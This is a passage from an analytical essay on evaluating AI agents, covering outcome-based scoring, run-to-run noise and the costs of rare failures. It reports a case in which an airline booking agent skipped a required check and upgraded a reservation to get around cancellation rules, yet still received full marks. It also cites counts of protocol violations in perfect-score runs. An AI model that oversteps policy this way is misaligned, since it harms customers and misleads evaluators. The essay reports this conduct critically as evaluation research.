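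One case in *Soteria* (2026) closely resembles the unopened strike notice. A customer asked an airline's agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, to cancel two reservations. The agent had to check first whether any of the flights had already been flown, but it never did. It also upgraded one reservation to business class to get around the cancellation rules. The agent still received full marks on the benchmark because cancelling was the expected result.

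According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), the booking tool accepts any correctly written command, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without giving the agent an error message.

Rerunning the task would not expose this agent, because the facts of the case stay the same and an agent that skips the check passes every time. The evaluator has to change the hidden fact, for example by including reservations whose flights have been flown, or check the agent's procedure directly. Training methods that use reruns have the same limitation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives a coding agent credit for single steps by restoring the state before a step, trying a different action and comparing the results. This is more precise than rewarding the whole run, but a skipped check still goes unpenalized if the final test doesn't depend on it.

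Some breaches are not decision errors. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counted 723 violations in runs with perfect scores, and 449 of them consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the benchmark's protocol but probably harmed nobody. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks, out of 50, in which the policy was ambiguous enough to allow more than one correct action. An evaluator can avoid inflating the count by estimating the expected harm of each breach. The skipped check in the flight case costs about 17 euros, while a message in the wrong format does almost no harm. In medicine the harm can be much greater, as with the harmful decisions that ClinTraj found behind correct diagnoses.

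### When many results are enough

A defender of outcome scoring can reply that luck evens out over enough trials, so the better agent gets the better results. This happens quickly when the agents differ a lot. Over 20 bookings, a careful agent that fails 10% of the time will average two failures, and a careless one that fails 40% of the time will average eight. An evaluator who calls an agent careless after five or more failures will misjudge each kind of agent about 5% of the time.

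Small differences take much longer to detect. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 12% one with the same accuracy takes about 2,600 bookings. Evaluations of real agents have this problem too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a programming benchmark and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run of each task they counted. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on one programming task, detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version and telling different agents apart takes between 39 and 113. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 in different runs of the same expense task.

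The trials also have to be independent, and a thousand bookings affected by the same strike are not. The agents have to face equally difficult cases and stay the same throughout, but developers often update their models.

The measure of success also matters, because more trials can't correct a bad one. An assistant that never looks for a strike notice leaves its users with a regret in 10% of bookings. One that always looks leaves them with a regret in about 13%, because it sometimes finds a notice and buys a refundable fare for a trip that goes ahead after all. An evaluator who counts regrets will prefer the careless assistant, however many bookings there are. The average regret per booking gives the correct ranking, at 40 euros for the careless assistant and about 23 for the careful one.

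Rare disasters are the hardest to learn about from results. If skipping a check makes one in a thousand bookings go badly wrong, an assistant that always skips it still has a 5% chance of making 3,000 bookings without a disaster. An evaluator who estimates how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be can penalize the assistant the first time it skips the check.
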